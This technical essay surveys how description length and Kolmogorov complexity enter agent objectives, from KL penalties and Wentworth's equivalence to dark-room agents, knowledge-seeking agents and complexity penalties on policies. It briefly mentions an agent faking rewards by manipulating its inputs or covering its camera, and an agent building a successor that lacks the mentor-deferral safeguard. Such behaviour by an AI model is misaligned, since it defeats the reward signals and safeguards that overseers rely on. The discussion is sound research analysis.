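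In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter made this last point more strongly, arguing that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. People can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Another commenter replied that if past rewards are a reliable guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. A third suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of the text as well as to single tokens, since a conversation full of silences would look odd in summary.

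Designers can also build pessimism into the reward. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. With a reward model designed to avoid overestimates, it did better without the penalty, which had ruled out some good policies.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a Bayesian agent's doubts about new situations as a safeguard. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. For any simple event E that has not yet happened, the prior gives some weight to the hypothesis that E will bring a reward of −L forever. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), for some constant C, this possibility pulls the agent's expected value below −1 as soon as E happens, and the agent hands control to a trusted mentor.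 Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never triggers such an event before a mentor has.

In Cohen and colleagues' theorem, a simple new event gives the agent an opportunity to start maximising, but here it makes the agent stop, and simpler events have a stronger effect. In this case, a description-length prior holds back a maximiser by making it doubt what will follow, without penalising its policy.

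The safeguard becomes less practical for events that take longer to describe, because L has to double with every extra bit. If K(E) + C is 30 bits, L must be about a billion. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, but their bound contains a term of 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3) after T steps. When L is a billion, the bound guarantees nothing until T exceeds 10⁵⁶, though the agent may do well much sooner. They also note that the agent is incomputable, avoids good new events as well as bad ones, and might build a successor that lacks the safeguard.

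## Is maximising utility the same as minimising description length?

Maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected description length if one builds the code from the utility function. Such a code gives better outcomes shorter descriptions, however complicated those outcomes are. An agent that instead minimises Kolmogorov complexity, the description length in a universal code, seeks out monotonous surroundings. Both codes describe outcomes, not plans or policies.

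### Turning a utility function into a code

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (John Wentworth, 2021) bases its equivalence on a link between probabilities and code lengths. Morse code uses a single dot for the common letter "e" and four symbols for the rarer "q". In general, the best code for a probability distribution P uses −log₂ P(x) bits for outcome x, so an outcome with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Lengths can be fractional because they are averages, and a code can encode many outcomes together.

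Wentworth converts utilities into probabilities:

P(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z

Here α is any positive number and Z is the sum of 2^(αu(x)) over all outcomes. (Wentworth uses powers of e instead of 2.) The description of x then takes log₂ Z − αu(x) bits. Since log₂ Z is the same for every outcome, raising expected utility by 1 shortens the expected description by α bits.

Suppose a builder can end up with a house, a shed or an unused pile of timber, and α is 1. Then Z = 8 + 2 + 1 = 11.

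| Outcome | Utility | P | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 3 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Shed | 1 | 18% | 2.46 |
| Timber | 0 | 9% | 3.46 |

The builder can either put up a shed, which is certain to succeed, or attempt a house, which fails half the time and then leaves only the timber. Attempting the house has the higher expected utility (1.5 against 1) and the shorter expected description (1.96 bits against 2.46).

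P represents what the builder is trying to make the world look like. The forecast is a separate distribution, Q, which depends on what the builder does. P gives the house a probability of 73 per cent, although the builder expects an attempt to succeed half the time. At α = 2, P would give the house 93 per cent, but the builder would make the same choices, so α is as arbitrary as the exchange rate λ.

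### Entropy and divergence

The expected length splits into two parts:

expected bits = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

H(Q) is the entropy of the result, which measures how unpredictable it is, and D(Q‖P) is the KL divergence of Q from P. The sum is 0 + 2.46 for the certain shed and 1 + 0.96 for the attempted house. Wentworth therefore interprets a utility maximiser as making the world more predictable and more like P.

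If a builder could bring about any distribution and minimised only the divergence, they would copy P exactly and end up with a pile of timber 9 per cent of the time. Copying P takes an average of 1.10 bits, all of it entropy, while guaranteeing a house takes only 0.46 bits, all of it divergence. One commenter objected that only the entropy matters for a builder who can bring about any distribution. Wentworth replied that the divergence still determines which outcome to make certain. Making any of the three outcomes certain gives zero entropy, so they differ only in their divergence, which is lowest for the house.

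In some situations, such as Wentworth's example of thermodynamics, the agent cannot change the entropy. In others, we can keep it fixed by adding something to the description. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the attempt succeeds. We can have someone toss the coin even if the builder chooses the shed, and record the result alongside the building. If P treats heads and tails as equally likely, this adds one bit to every description. The full record now has one bit of entropy whatever the builder does, and the divergences are 2.46 for the shed and 1.96 for the attempt. The difference of 0.5 equals the difference in expected utility. The builder's whole objective is now to make the world resemble P, whereas a KL penalty towards a default policy is only one term in an objective.

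### Unbounded utilities and easy targets

Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that no description can be shorter than zero bits, whereas some utilities, such as the number of paperclips, have no upper limit. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before the agent improves it. If the agent could make at most 10 paperclips, the initial world might take 100 bits to describe and the best one 1 bit. If it could make 10¹⁰⁰, the initial world might take 10¹⁰¹ bits and the best one still 1 bit.

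Wentworth's own reply also covers unbounded utilities. Let utility be the number of paperclips, let α be 1, and suppose at first that every world has fewer than n paperclips. Then Z is 2ⁿ − 1, and a world with x paperclips takes about n − x bits to describe. As n grows, every description length tends to infinity, but a world with five paperclips always takes two bits fewer than one with three. The agent can still rank outcomes by these differences, though nobody could use a code with infinitely long descriptions. Bounded utilities can cause the same problem, because if an agent likes infinitely many outcomes equally, their weights add up to infinity.

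Another commenter, localdeity, imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. An agent dislikes a random quarter of them and likes all the others equally. It takes 100 bits to specify any state and 99.58 bits to specify one that the agent likes, so giving the agent everything it wants saves less than half a bit. localdeity took this as evidence that compression is a poor measure of what an optimiser achieves. Wentworth considered the small number appropriate, because so many states satisfy the agent and other agents lose little by letting it succeed.

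The half-bit figure compares two codes, one for all states and one for the liked states alone, whereas Wentworth's construction uses a single code. If liked states have utility 1 and disliked states 0, moving from a random state to a liked one raises expected utility by 0.25 and saves 0.25α bits, which is 25 bits if α is 100. The equivalence therefore holds in this world too, but the number of bits saved depends on α, which is arbitrary. Counting states gives a definite number but ignores how much the agent prefers one state to another.

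It also doesn't account for effort. In localdeity's example, a wall has ten rows of ten pigeonholes, and someone has to put ten heavy rocks in them. Filling the top row narrows down the possibilities as much as filling the bottom row but takes more work. Wentworth answered that the extra energy could have improved something elsewhere, so the calculation should include that loss. localdeity was not convinced, because the energy needed to turn one huge stone die to a chosen face could instead turn a thousand small ones, which would narrow down the possibilities far more.

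### Short in which code?

Any utility function over a finite set of outcomes has a code of this kind, so the equivalence does not imply a preference for outcomes with low Kolmogorov complexity. One commenter asked about an agent that wants as many holes in a wall as possible, even though each hole makes the wall harder to describe. Wentworth answered that a suitable code would give smooth walls longer descriptions than walls with holes.

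Suppose an agent wants a wall of 1,000 black and white tiles to show one particular pattern, which someone chose by tossing a coin for each tile. The pattern's Kolmogorov complexity is about 1,000 bits, while that of an all-white wall is perhaps a few dozen. Suppose also that the pattern has a utility of 1, every other pattern has a utility of 0, and α is 1,010. The pattern the agent wants then has a probability of 99.9 per cent and takes about a thousandth of a bit to describe, while the all-white wall takes 1,010 bits.

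The code achieves this because it already contains the pattern. A person without the code would first need a description of P. For any computable P,

K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P) + c

where c is a constant. A short description in the agent's code therefore guarantees a low Kolmogorov complexity only if P, and so the utility function behind it, is itself simple.

Consider an agent whose code is universal, so that it minimises the expected complexity K(h) of its own history. Its objective is the outcome penalty from the first section's table with the utility U set to zero. Suppose it lives for 1,000 cycles and can spend them in a dark room, where every percept is 0, or at a window, where each percept is as unpredictable as a coin toss. "Stay, and see 0" repeated 1,000 times might take 50 bits to describe. The history at the window takes about 1,000 bits more, so the agent chooses the dark room.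 If it also cared about reward, and the window offered one extra unit in total, it would still choose the dark room whenever λ was above 0.001. Covering its camera would simplify its history just as well as moving to the dark room.

Histories don't have to be uniform to be simple. A screen that displays the digits of the square root of 2 never repeats itself, but a short program can generate everything on it. More generally, in a deterministic environment μ,

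K(h) ≤ K(μ) + K(π) + K(m) + c

because a program can simulate the policy and the environment for m cycles. A short policy in a simple deterministic world therefore has a simple history, however eventful it looks. The agent mainly avoids randomness and details that take a long time to specify. Most surroundings have plenty of both, which is why a place where nothing happens suits it so well.

### The dark-room objection

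Critics have raised the same problem for the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a theory of the brain which holds that living things act to minimise surprise. The surprise of a sensation s is −log₂ P(s), its length in the best code for P, and free energy is an upper bound on it. They object that an animal that minimised surprise would find a dark, silent room and stay there. In a comment on Wentworth's post, mattmacdermott pointed out that Friston's formula for choosing policies contains the same expected code length as Wentworth's, and that Friston often builds P from a utility function in the same way.

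*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the organism's model as well as its sensations. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1 per cent and divides the other 99 per cent equally among 32 sights in a meadow. Each moment of darkness then has a surprise of 6.6 bits, and each sight in the meadow 5.0 bits. The sensations in the dark room never vary, but the animal is less surprised in the meadow, so it leaves. Cave-dwelling species stay in the dark because their models make it unsurprising.

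Like Wentworth's code, this model has the animal's needs built in. But the reply works only if the model doesn't adapt to the dark. A universal predictor would soon learn to expect darkness. If the dark history has a complexity of 50 bits, the predictor's total surprise over the whole stay would be about 50 bits. In the meadow, if the sights are random, its surprise would exceed that total after about ten moments.

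Sun and Firestone (2020) argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that a desire to avoid surprise gives a person who gets hungry in a dark room no reason to go and eat, because hunger is highly predictable. An expectation that no evidence could change, such as "I drink water when I'm thirsty", might provide a reason. But people do abandon this expectation when the water is unsafe or they are fasting.

Sun and Firestone also worry that the reply could explain any behaviour. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger there, perhaps they dance because they predict that they won't stay still. They compare this reasoning with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that such explanations are either false or trivially true.

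Thornton, the information theorist in the 2012 conversation, makes a similar criticism with four imaginary robots that film football matches. Each sees a pink blob in its picture and tries to reduce its surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline. Another expects blobs, so it does nothing. A third expects fine textures and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The last recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot whose model leads to the least surprise on average. Clark, the philosopher, doubts that this is enough, because someone still has to specify the robot's job and the period over which to average.

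The robots show that we can infer little about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it minimises surprise until we specify the model. The same is true of minimising description length in Wentworth's sense, which allows every behaviour that maximising expected utility allows.

Defenders of the theory have answered Sun and Firestone in two ways. *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) treats goals as predictions with high precision, meaning that they carry a lot of weight against conflicting evidence. Some predictions about the body's needs are precise from birth, and others become precise through habit or the influence of parents and peers. No fixed hierarchy ranks them, so the account allows for people who go on hunger strike. Sun and Firestone's summary of this account, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, is that an organism predicts a full stomach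 and then eats to make the prediction true.

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an organism should minimise the free energy it expects over a long future. Their formula includes a term that favours actions likely to change the organism's beliefs, so the organism leaves the dark room to explore, even if this is more surprising at first. They say that this term follows from the mathematics and leads to testable predictions, for example about eye movements, but they concede that the free-energy principle itself is a framework, not a testable hypothesis. In *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, Lundh (2026) replies similarly to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who restated the objection in a recent book. Lundh argues that a person who enters a dark room turns on the light, which resolves uncertainty about what is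 there.

Neither answer would get the agent that minimises K(h) out of its dark room. Its code has no goals built in, and nothing it could learn outside would improve on the nearly zero bits per cycle it already achieves. It would leave only if its objective also rewarded learning.

### Agents that seek surprise or information

The knowledge-seeking agent that Laurent Orseau introduced in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) predicts its environment with a universal mixture ξ, as AIXI does, but its only objective is to learn, so it tries to explore the world instead of collecting rewards. Aslanides and colleagues give two versions that seek improbable histories. The "Square" agent has a utility of −ξ(h), and the "Shannon" agent has a utility of −log ξ(h). Since −log₂ ξ(h) is roughly the complexity of the percepts given the actions, the Shannon agent's preferences are approximately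 the reverse of those of the agent in the dark room.

In a deterministic world, seeking improbable percepts is a good way to learn. Suppose four deterministic hypotheses are equally likely. If two predict one result of an experiment and two predict another, the expected surprise is 1 bit, and the result always eliminates half of the hypotheses. If three agree, the expected surprise is 0.81 bits. If all four agree, it is zero, and the agent learns nothing. The Shannon agent therefore prefers the experiment that splits the hypotheses evenly.

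Random noise breaks this link between surprise and learning. *Novelty or Surprise?* (2013) describes the usual example, a television screen that shows only static. Every new picture is highly improbable, so the Shannon agent would watch forever, even though it has nothing left to learn.

A third version, KL-KSA, avoids this by using information gain as its utility. Information gain is the KL divergence between the agent's probabilities for its hypotheses after a percept and those before it. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. The next toss has an expected surprise of 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 bits are information about the coin and 0.50 bits are noise. Once the agent is sure the coin is fair, each toss still has a surprise of 1 bit, but the information gain is zero.

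The three objectives lead to three different places:

| Place | Surprise per percept | Information gain per percept | Agent that prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | almost 0 | almost 0 | minimises K(h) |
| Screen of static, 8 random bits per percept | 8 bits | almost 0 | Shannon agent |
| Unfamiliar deterministic machine | 1 bit until understood | 1 bit until understood | KL-KSA |

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al., 2013) proves that KL-KSA doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it could never escape from. It also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. However, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* shows that such agents may fail to seek knowledge if some hypotheses can stop producing percepts and the probabilities aren't rescaled to allow for this.

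In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau argues that an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its inputs but cannot fake knowledge. An agent that minimises K(h) has a shortcut similar to faking rewards, since it can cover its camera. A knowledge-seeking agent that did this would cut itself off from the knowledge it is designed to seek.

Kolmogorov complexity can also be part of an objective that favours neither dark rooms nor static. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, define an agent's "interactivity" as

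K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour given past behaviour)

where behaviour includes both observations and actions. In a dark room, both terms are small. In front of a screen of static, both are large, because past static doesn't help to predict future static. Interactivity is high only if the agent's future is complex but its past makes that future predictable.

By this definition, an agent could also score well by recording 1,000 random bits and replaying them. The replay takes about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch, but almost none given the recording. The agent's memory limits how much it can record, and Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's highest possible interactivity depends on its capacity.

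Since K is uncomputable, their experiments use prediction errors instead. The agent scores higher when a predictor that keeps learning does better than a frozen copy of itself, so it needs behaviour that is learnable but not yet learned. They tested agents that observe only their own actions. An agent with a deep linear network produced slowly changing waves and kept its score up. An agent with a standard nonlinear network eventually produced actions with no predictable structure, and its score collapsed.

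## Does an agent have a reason to prefer simple policies?

An ideal Bayesian agent has no reason to prefer a simple policy to a complicated one with the same expected utility. An agent that estimates the value of its policies from a limited number of trials does have a reason, because a search through many policies tends to turn up some that did well only by luck. So does an agent that loses utility by using memory or computing time.

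AIXI applies Occam's razor to hypotheses. People give similar advice about conduct, such as keeping one's rules simple and regularly checking them for needless exceptions. In an online discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski asked whether any theory justifies this advice, under the name "instrumental Occam".

### Why the argument for simple hypotheses doesn't carry over

Probabilities add up to one, so at most 1,000 hypotheses can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. Every hypothesis beyond some level of complexity must therefore have a lower probability than that. Codes are limited in the same way. There are only 1,024 strings of ten bits, so an efficient code assigns them to likely hypotheses. Any prior over infinitely many hypotheses must favour simple ones in this weak sense, whatever the world is like.

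Unlike probabilities, the expected utilities of different policies don't have to sum to one. An agent can learn that one policy is better than it thought without any other becoming worse, and infinitely many policies can have a value of 0.9. Adding an instruction to a good policy to recite a million particular random digits in a situation that can never arise adds over three million bits to its description but doesn't change its value. Demski concluded that a Bayesian decision maker doesn't care whether a policy is a huge table of responses or an elegant rule.

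### Simple hypotheses lead to simple policies

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, answered that a preference for simple hypotheses already produces simple policies. Kosoy's agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. It usually picks a simple hypothesis, because those have more prior weight. As in the earlier bound on K(π*), the best policy for a hypothesis is at most a constant number of bits longer than the hypothesis. If finding the best policy takes too much computation, the agent can use a heuristic, and the heuristic's length replaces the constant.

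This explains why such an agent tends to have simple policies, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer them. If a 10,000-bit policy is better than a 100-bit policy by one part in a million under a 20,000-bit hypothesis, Kosoy's agent follows the longer policy.

Kosoy's second suggestion comes closer to a razor for policies. In actor-critic methods, a common type of reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy π together with a function V that estimates how much reward π will earn from each state. Kosoy treats the pair as a partial hypothesis about the environment, which states only that following π earns at least as much as V predicts. This holds if, in every state s,

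V(s) ≤ (1 − γ)R(s) + γE[V(s′)]

where R(s) is the reward in that state, s′ is the next state under π, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the prior weight of a partial hypothesis halves with each bit needed to describe V and π, the agent will be slower to believe a high estimate for a long policy. A pair that is ten bits longer than a rival starts with about a thousandth of its weight. But ten bits of evidence that the longer policy really earns what V predicts make up the difference, so the agent is cautious about long policies only while it is unsure how well they work.

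### Treating actions as something to predict

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI and neuroscience, suggested that an agent could build a probabilistic model that includes its own actions, like any other uncertain event, and then condition the model on things going well. If the model assigns higher probability to simpler hypotheses, it does the same for simpler behaviour, so Occam's razor for policies becomes a special case of Occam's razor for hypotheses. This is planning as inference, which leads to V − λK if the prior over policies is 2^(−K).

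Demski replied that the bias towards simple policies then looks more like a flaw than an advantage, because it is just an assumption with no clear purpose. Byrnes defended the method on practical grounds, arguing that it lets an agent plan with everything it uses to understand the world, including analogies and ideas picked up from watching others.

Demski's objection seems right for an agent that knows how good its policies are. In the earlier example of a 10-bit policy worth 0.5 and a 14-bit policy worth 0.9, such an agent gains nothing by favouring the shorter policy in its prior. The probability that it will act in a certain way is not evidence that it should. Byrnes later doubted that the brain uses Occam's razor for either beliefs or actions, and thought it more likely that brains memorise small patterns and then try them in other contexts.

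### Searching for policies and being readable to others

Another participant defended simplicity as a guide to searching. If a problem has no simple solution, we may be unable to solve it anyway, so we lose little by assuming it has one. An agent with time to test a billion programs can try every program shorter than 29 bits. If the only good policy takes 60 bits, an agent that tests a billion random 60-bit programs has about a one in a billion chance of finding it.

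This justifies trying short programs first, but not penalising long ones. If the search finds a 20-bit policy with a value of 0.6 and a 25-bit policy with a value of 0.7, the agent should take the longer one. The argument also assumes blind trial and error. An agent that copies a skilled teacher, or improves a neural network in small steps, can reach a policy of millions of bits without testing all the shorter ones.

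Another suggested reason is that simple policies help an agent deal with other agents, including copies of itself, because those agents can read its policy and predict what it will do. Suppose a trading partner cooperates only after checking the agent's policy, and can check at most 1,000 bits. If cooperation is worth 0.3, a 1,000-bit policy that earns 0.6 alone gets 0.9 in total, which beats a 1,001-bit policy that earns 0.8. But V already includes the extra 0.3 if it takes the partner's response into account. The benefit also differs from a fixed penalty per bit, because shortening the policy to 900 bits gains nothing more. And predictability can be a weakness, as in rock, paper, scissors, where an opponent who can predict a player's moves will win every round.

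### How researchers regularise policies

Demski had supported the idea by saying that machine learning engineers regularise policies (discourage them from becoming too complex) in the same way as predictors. A commenter corrected this, and Demski accepted the correction. When a network learns to predict, engineers often use L2 regularisation, which penalises the squares of the network's weights, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Leading reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO and SAC instead give the agent a bonus for entropy, which encourages varied actions rather than a simple policy. Reinforcement learners that did use L2, such as DQN and versions of AlphaZero, applied it to networks with something to predict, such as future reward. The commenter guessed that simplicity helps an agent only with its predictions.

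Developers mostly use the KL penalty described earlier when training language models, and Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that all the leading models were trained this way.

Liu, Li and colleagues agree in *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (2019) that researchers had largely ignored L2 and dropout in reinforcement learning, but their results count against the commenter's guess. They tested four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks. L2 on the policy network clearly improved final reward in 19 of the 36 combinations, compared with 16 for an entropy bonus. L2 helped more often on the hard tasks (67 per cent of combinations) than on the easy ones (25 per cent). Regularising the value network, which makes the predictions, usually didn't help.

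The agents were trained and tested in the same environment, so the benefit didn't come from coping better with new environments. But the size of a network's weights is only loosely related to its description length, so the result is weak evidence for a penalty on K.

### A penalty that comes from limited data

One participant pointed out that reinforcement learners often choose a policy by its estimated value, and that these estimates are noisy. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment from picking that option. With 1,000 such options, the expected disappointment is about 3.2. An agent that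 searches through billions of policies is even more likely to pick one whose estimate was high by chance.

A complexity penalty can guard against this. Suppose the agent tests its policies in n independent episodes, each with a total reward between 0 and 1. Let V̂(π) be the average reward that π earns in these tests and V(π) its true value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the average is too high by t or more:

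P[V̂(π) − V(π) ≥ t] ≤ e^(−2nt²)

With 1,000 episodes and t = 0.05, this chance is at most e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent, which is reassuringly low for a single policy. But the chance that at least one of several policies gets lucky can be as high as the sum of their separate chances, a limit called the union bound. For 1,000 policies, this bound is more than 1, so it guarantees nothing.

The remedy is to allow a wider margin of error for some policies than for others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sets out the proof for predictors, and it works in the same way here. The agent first decides what total risk of error δ to accept, say 5 per cent. It then gives each policy a share of this risk equal to 2^(−K(π)) · δ. The weights 2^(−K) add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to a policy's share and solving for t gives its margin:

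t(π) = √((K(π) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value of every policy π is at least V̂(π) − t(π). Because this bound holds for all policies at once, it also holds for whichever one the agent picks after seeing the results. An agent that picks the policy with the highest V̂(π) − t(π) can therefore be confident, at level 1 − δ, that the policy's true value is at least that high.

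For δ = 0.05, the margins are:

| Length of the policy | 1,000 episodes | 100,000 episodes | 10 million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.070 | 0.0070 | 0.0007 |
| 100 bits | 0.190 | 0.0190 | 0.0019 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.590 | 0.0590 | 0.0059 |

Suppose a 10-bit policy averages 0.70 in the tests and a 100-bit policy averages 0.78. After 1,000 episodes, their penalised scores are 0.63 and 0.59, so the agent picks the shorter one. If the averages stay the same, it switches to the longer one after about 2,240 episodes in total. With unlimited data the penalty vanishes, and the agent picks the policy with the highest value, however long it is.

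This penalty grows with the square root of K, whereas λK grows in proportion to K. A straight line tangent to the square-root curve lies above it everywhere else, so a linear penalty plus a constant also gives a valid guarantee, though a looser one. If the line touches the curve at 100 bits, its slope λ is about 0.0009 per bit for 1,000 episodes and 0.00009 for 100,000. The amount of data, δ and the point where the line touches the curve together determine λ.

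### Why the weights should favour short policies

Demski's point about scarcity helps to explain this penalty. Unlike expected utility, the total risk of error is scarce, so the agent has to divide it among policies, just as it has to divide probability among hypotheses.

The proof doesn't require the agent to favour short policies. Wilson stresses that any prior gives a valid bound, provided that it doesn't depend on the data. An agent could give half of its total risk to one million-bit policy, and that policy would then have a small margin. Giving the largest shares to short policies makes sense only if good policies tend to be short.

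Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that something similar is true of prediction. Averaged over every possible way to label a set of objects "yes" or "no", all learners perform at chance on new objects. But almost all of these labellings are incompressible, while labels in real data are highly compressible. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into pictures and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks did well even though the pictures looked nothing like photographs, and a bound based on the networks' compressed size accounted for most of their accuracy. Whether good policies are as compressible as good predictors depends on the task.

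Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) applied a related bound to robots in *PAC-Bayes Control*. They warn that a robot trained to do as well as possible on a limited set of objects may learn an overly complex policy that works only for those objects. Their method chooses a probability distribution over policies, with a penalty that depends on its KL divergence from a default distribution fixed in advance. With 1,000 simulated training environments, they could guarantee with high probability that a simulated vehicle would avoid collisions in new environments 87.9 per cent of the time on average. For a small drone the guaranteed rate was 88.6 per cent, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

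The bound in terms of K requires far more data for large policies. K is at most the size of the compressed file containing the policy, plus the length of the software that unpacks it. If the file is one megabyte, the agent needs about 280 million episodes to reduce the margin to 0.1.

The bound also assumes independent episodes, but many agents learn from one long stream of experience, in which each state depends on the one before. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin et al., 2025) derives a bound for this case that accounts for the mixing time, roughly how long the effects of the present state take to fade. If they take 100 steps to fade, 100,000 steps provide about as much information as 1,000 independent samples. This bound gives useful guarantees for SAC on several control tasks.

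### When the simpler policy does worse

The bound limits how much worse a policy can be than it looked in the tests, but it doesn't predict which of two policies will do better. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives an example in which an agent labels pictures of clothing. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. After training, a standard agent always gives the label it considers most likely, so if that label is wrong for a new picture, the agent repeats it until the episode ends. A better policy tries the other labels in order of likelihood.

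Suppose the first guess is wrong for one new picture in ten, each wrong guess loses a point, and an episode lasts at most 20 guesses. The first policy repeats a wrong guess until the episode ends, so it loses an average of 2 points per picture. The second policy tries a different label after each mistake. With ten possible labels, it makes at most nine wrong guesses, so it loses an average of at most 0.9 points per picture. Both policies label every training picture correctly on the first guess, so a complexity penalty would favour the first policy, which needs no instructions for what to do after a mistake.

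A complexity penalty would probably help in another of their examples, where a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map. With enough training, the robot can learn to read all the training zoos' maps perfectly, but it will misread some new ones. A policy that reads maps is presumably longer than one that looks through windows, so the penalty would favour looking through windows. That is the better choice if the robot misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps.

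Ghosh and colleagues recommend choosing the policy with the highest average reward across all the environments that fit the training data, weighted by their probabilities. They prove that this policy has the highest expected reward in testing if the prior is correct. The chosen policy works through the labels in order or looks through the windows because doing so gives a higher average reward. The policy's length does not affect the choice.

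### Why AIXI doesn't need this penalty

AIXI makes the same kind of calculation over all computable environments. It computes V(π) from its weighted hypotheses instead of averaging n trial runs, so the calculation already allows for the possibility that past success was luck.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment to correct the optimizer's curse. Suppose three options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates are equally large. The highest of the three estimates averages 1.20, but the true value of that option averages only 0.60. Because values and errors vary equally, a Bayesian halves every estimate, which brings the average of the highest one down to the correct 0.60. The adjustment depends on how noisy the estimates are, not on the length of the options' descriptions. If the agent also subtracted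 a complexity penalty, it would sometimes reject a policy it had already assessed correctly.

However, the Bayesian adjustment depends on the quality of the prior, while Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of episodes. A complexity penalty is therefore more useful to an agent that can't rely on its prior or can't carry out the full calculation. Such agents include practical versions of AIXI that estimate values by simulating a limited number of possible futures.

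### Paying for storage and computation

Even an agent that knows the exact value of every policy can have a reason to prefer a short one if length itself reduces its reward. Suppose a space probe receives its policy by radio at 1,000 bits per second and loses 0.0001 in reward for each second it waits. Then the penalty λ is 10⁻⁷ per bit, and the probe loses 0.1 in reward by receiving a million-bit policy. The relevant length is the size of the compressed file, given the software already on board.

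K is a poor measure of other costs. Once the policy has arrived, it takes up memory in the form in which the probe runs it, which may be much longer than the compressed file. K also ignores running time. If both matter, the agent should choose between programs p, not policies, and maximise

V(p) − λℓ(p) − κT(p)

where ℓ(p) is the program's length, T(p) is its running time and κ is the cost per second. Suppose the probe has to make 1,000 decisions, and a second of computing also costs 0.0001. A table of responses takes 8 million bits but gives answers at once, so it costs 0.8. A search program takes only 5,000 bits but needs ten seconds per decision, so it costs about 1.0. The table is cheaper, even though both programs produce the same policy and therefore have the same K(π).

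Such losses don't conflict with expected utility theory. If V already includes the reward that the probe loses by waiting, no separate penalty is necessary. They also don't make an agent change its mind, as a penalty on the whole policy did in the earlier two-branch example. Suppose the probe needs some extra bits only in the second branch. If it can download them on arrival, it waits for them only if it reaches that branch, so its plan and its later choice agree. If it has to load everything before departure, it may leave them out, but then it can't switch to a policy that needs them later.

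## Is the weight on simplicity a belief or a preference?

The choices of an agent like AIXI don't reveal whether its weight on simple worlds is a belief or a preference. AIXI multiplies the value of an action in each possible world by a weight of 2^(−K), and only the products affect what it does. The weight can be read as a probability, which makes simple worlds more likely, or as part of the agent's utility, which makes them more important. The two readings still differ over what the agent can learn and be wrong about. They apply only to the weight on hypotheses about the environment, because a penalty on the agent's own policy works differently.

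### Moving the weight from probability to utility

Suppose world B takes two more bits to describe than world A, so A has four times the weight. An agent can save either 10 people in A or 30 people in B.

| | Weight as belief | Weight as concern |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability of B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value of a life in A | 1 | 1.6 |
| Value of a life in B | 1 | 0.4 |
| Score for saving 10 in A | 0.8 × 10 × 1 = 8 | 0.5 × 10 × 1.6 = 8 |
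| Score for saving 30 in B | 0.2 × 30 × 1 = 6 | 0.5 × 30 × 0.4 = 6 |

A believing agent thinks A is more likely and values all lives equally. A caring agent thinks the worlds are equally likely but values a life in A four times as much. They always make the same choice, because

Σ_w p(w) · u(w, a) = Σ_w [p(w)/c(w)] · [c(w) · u(w, a)]

for any positive factor c(w) that depends on the world w but not on the action a. With infinitely many worlds, equal probabilities can't add up to 1. But the agent needs only the products, so it can do without probabilities and treat 2^(−K) purely as a measure of concern.

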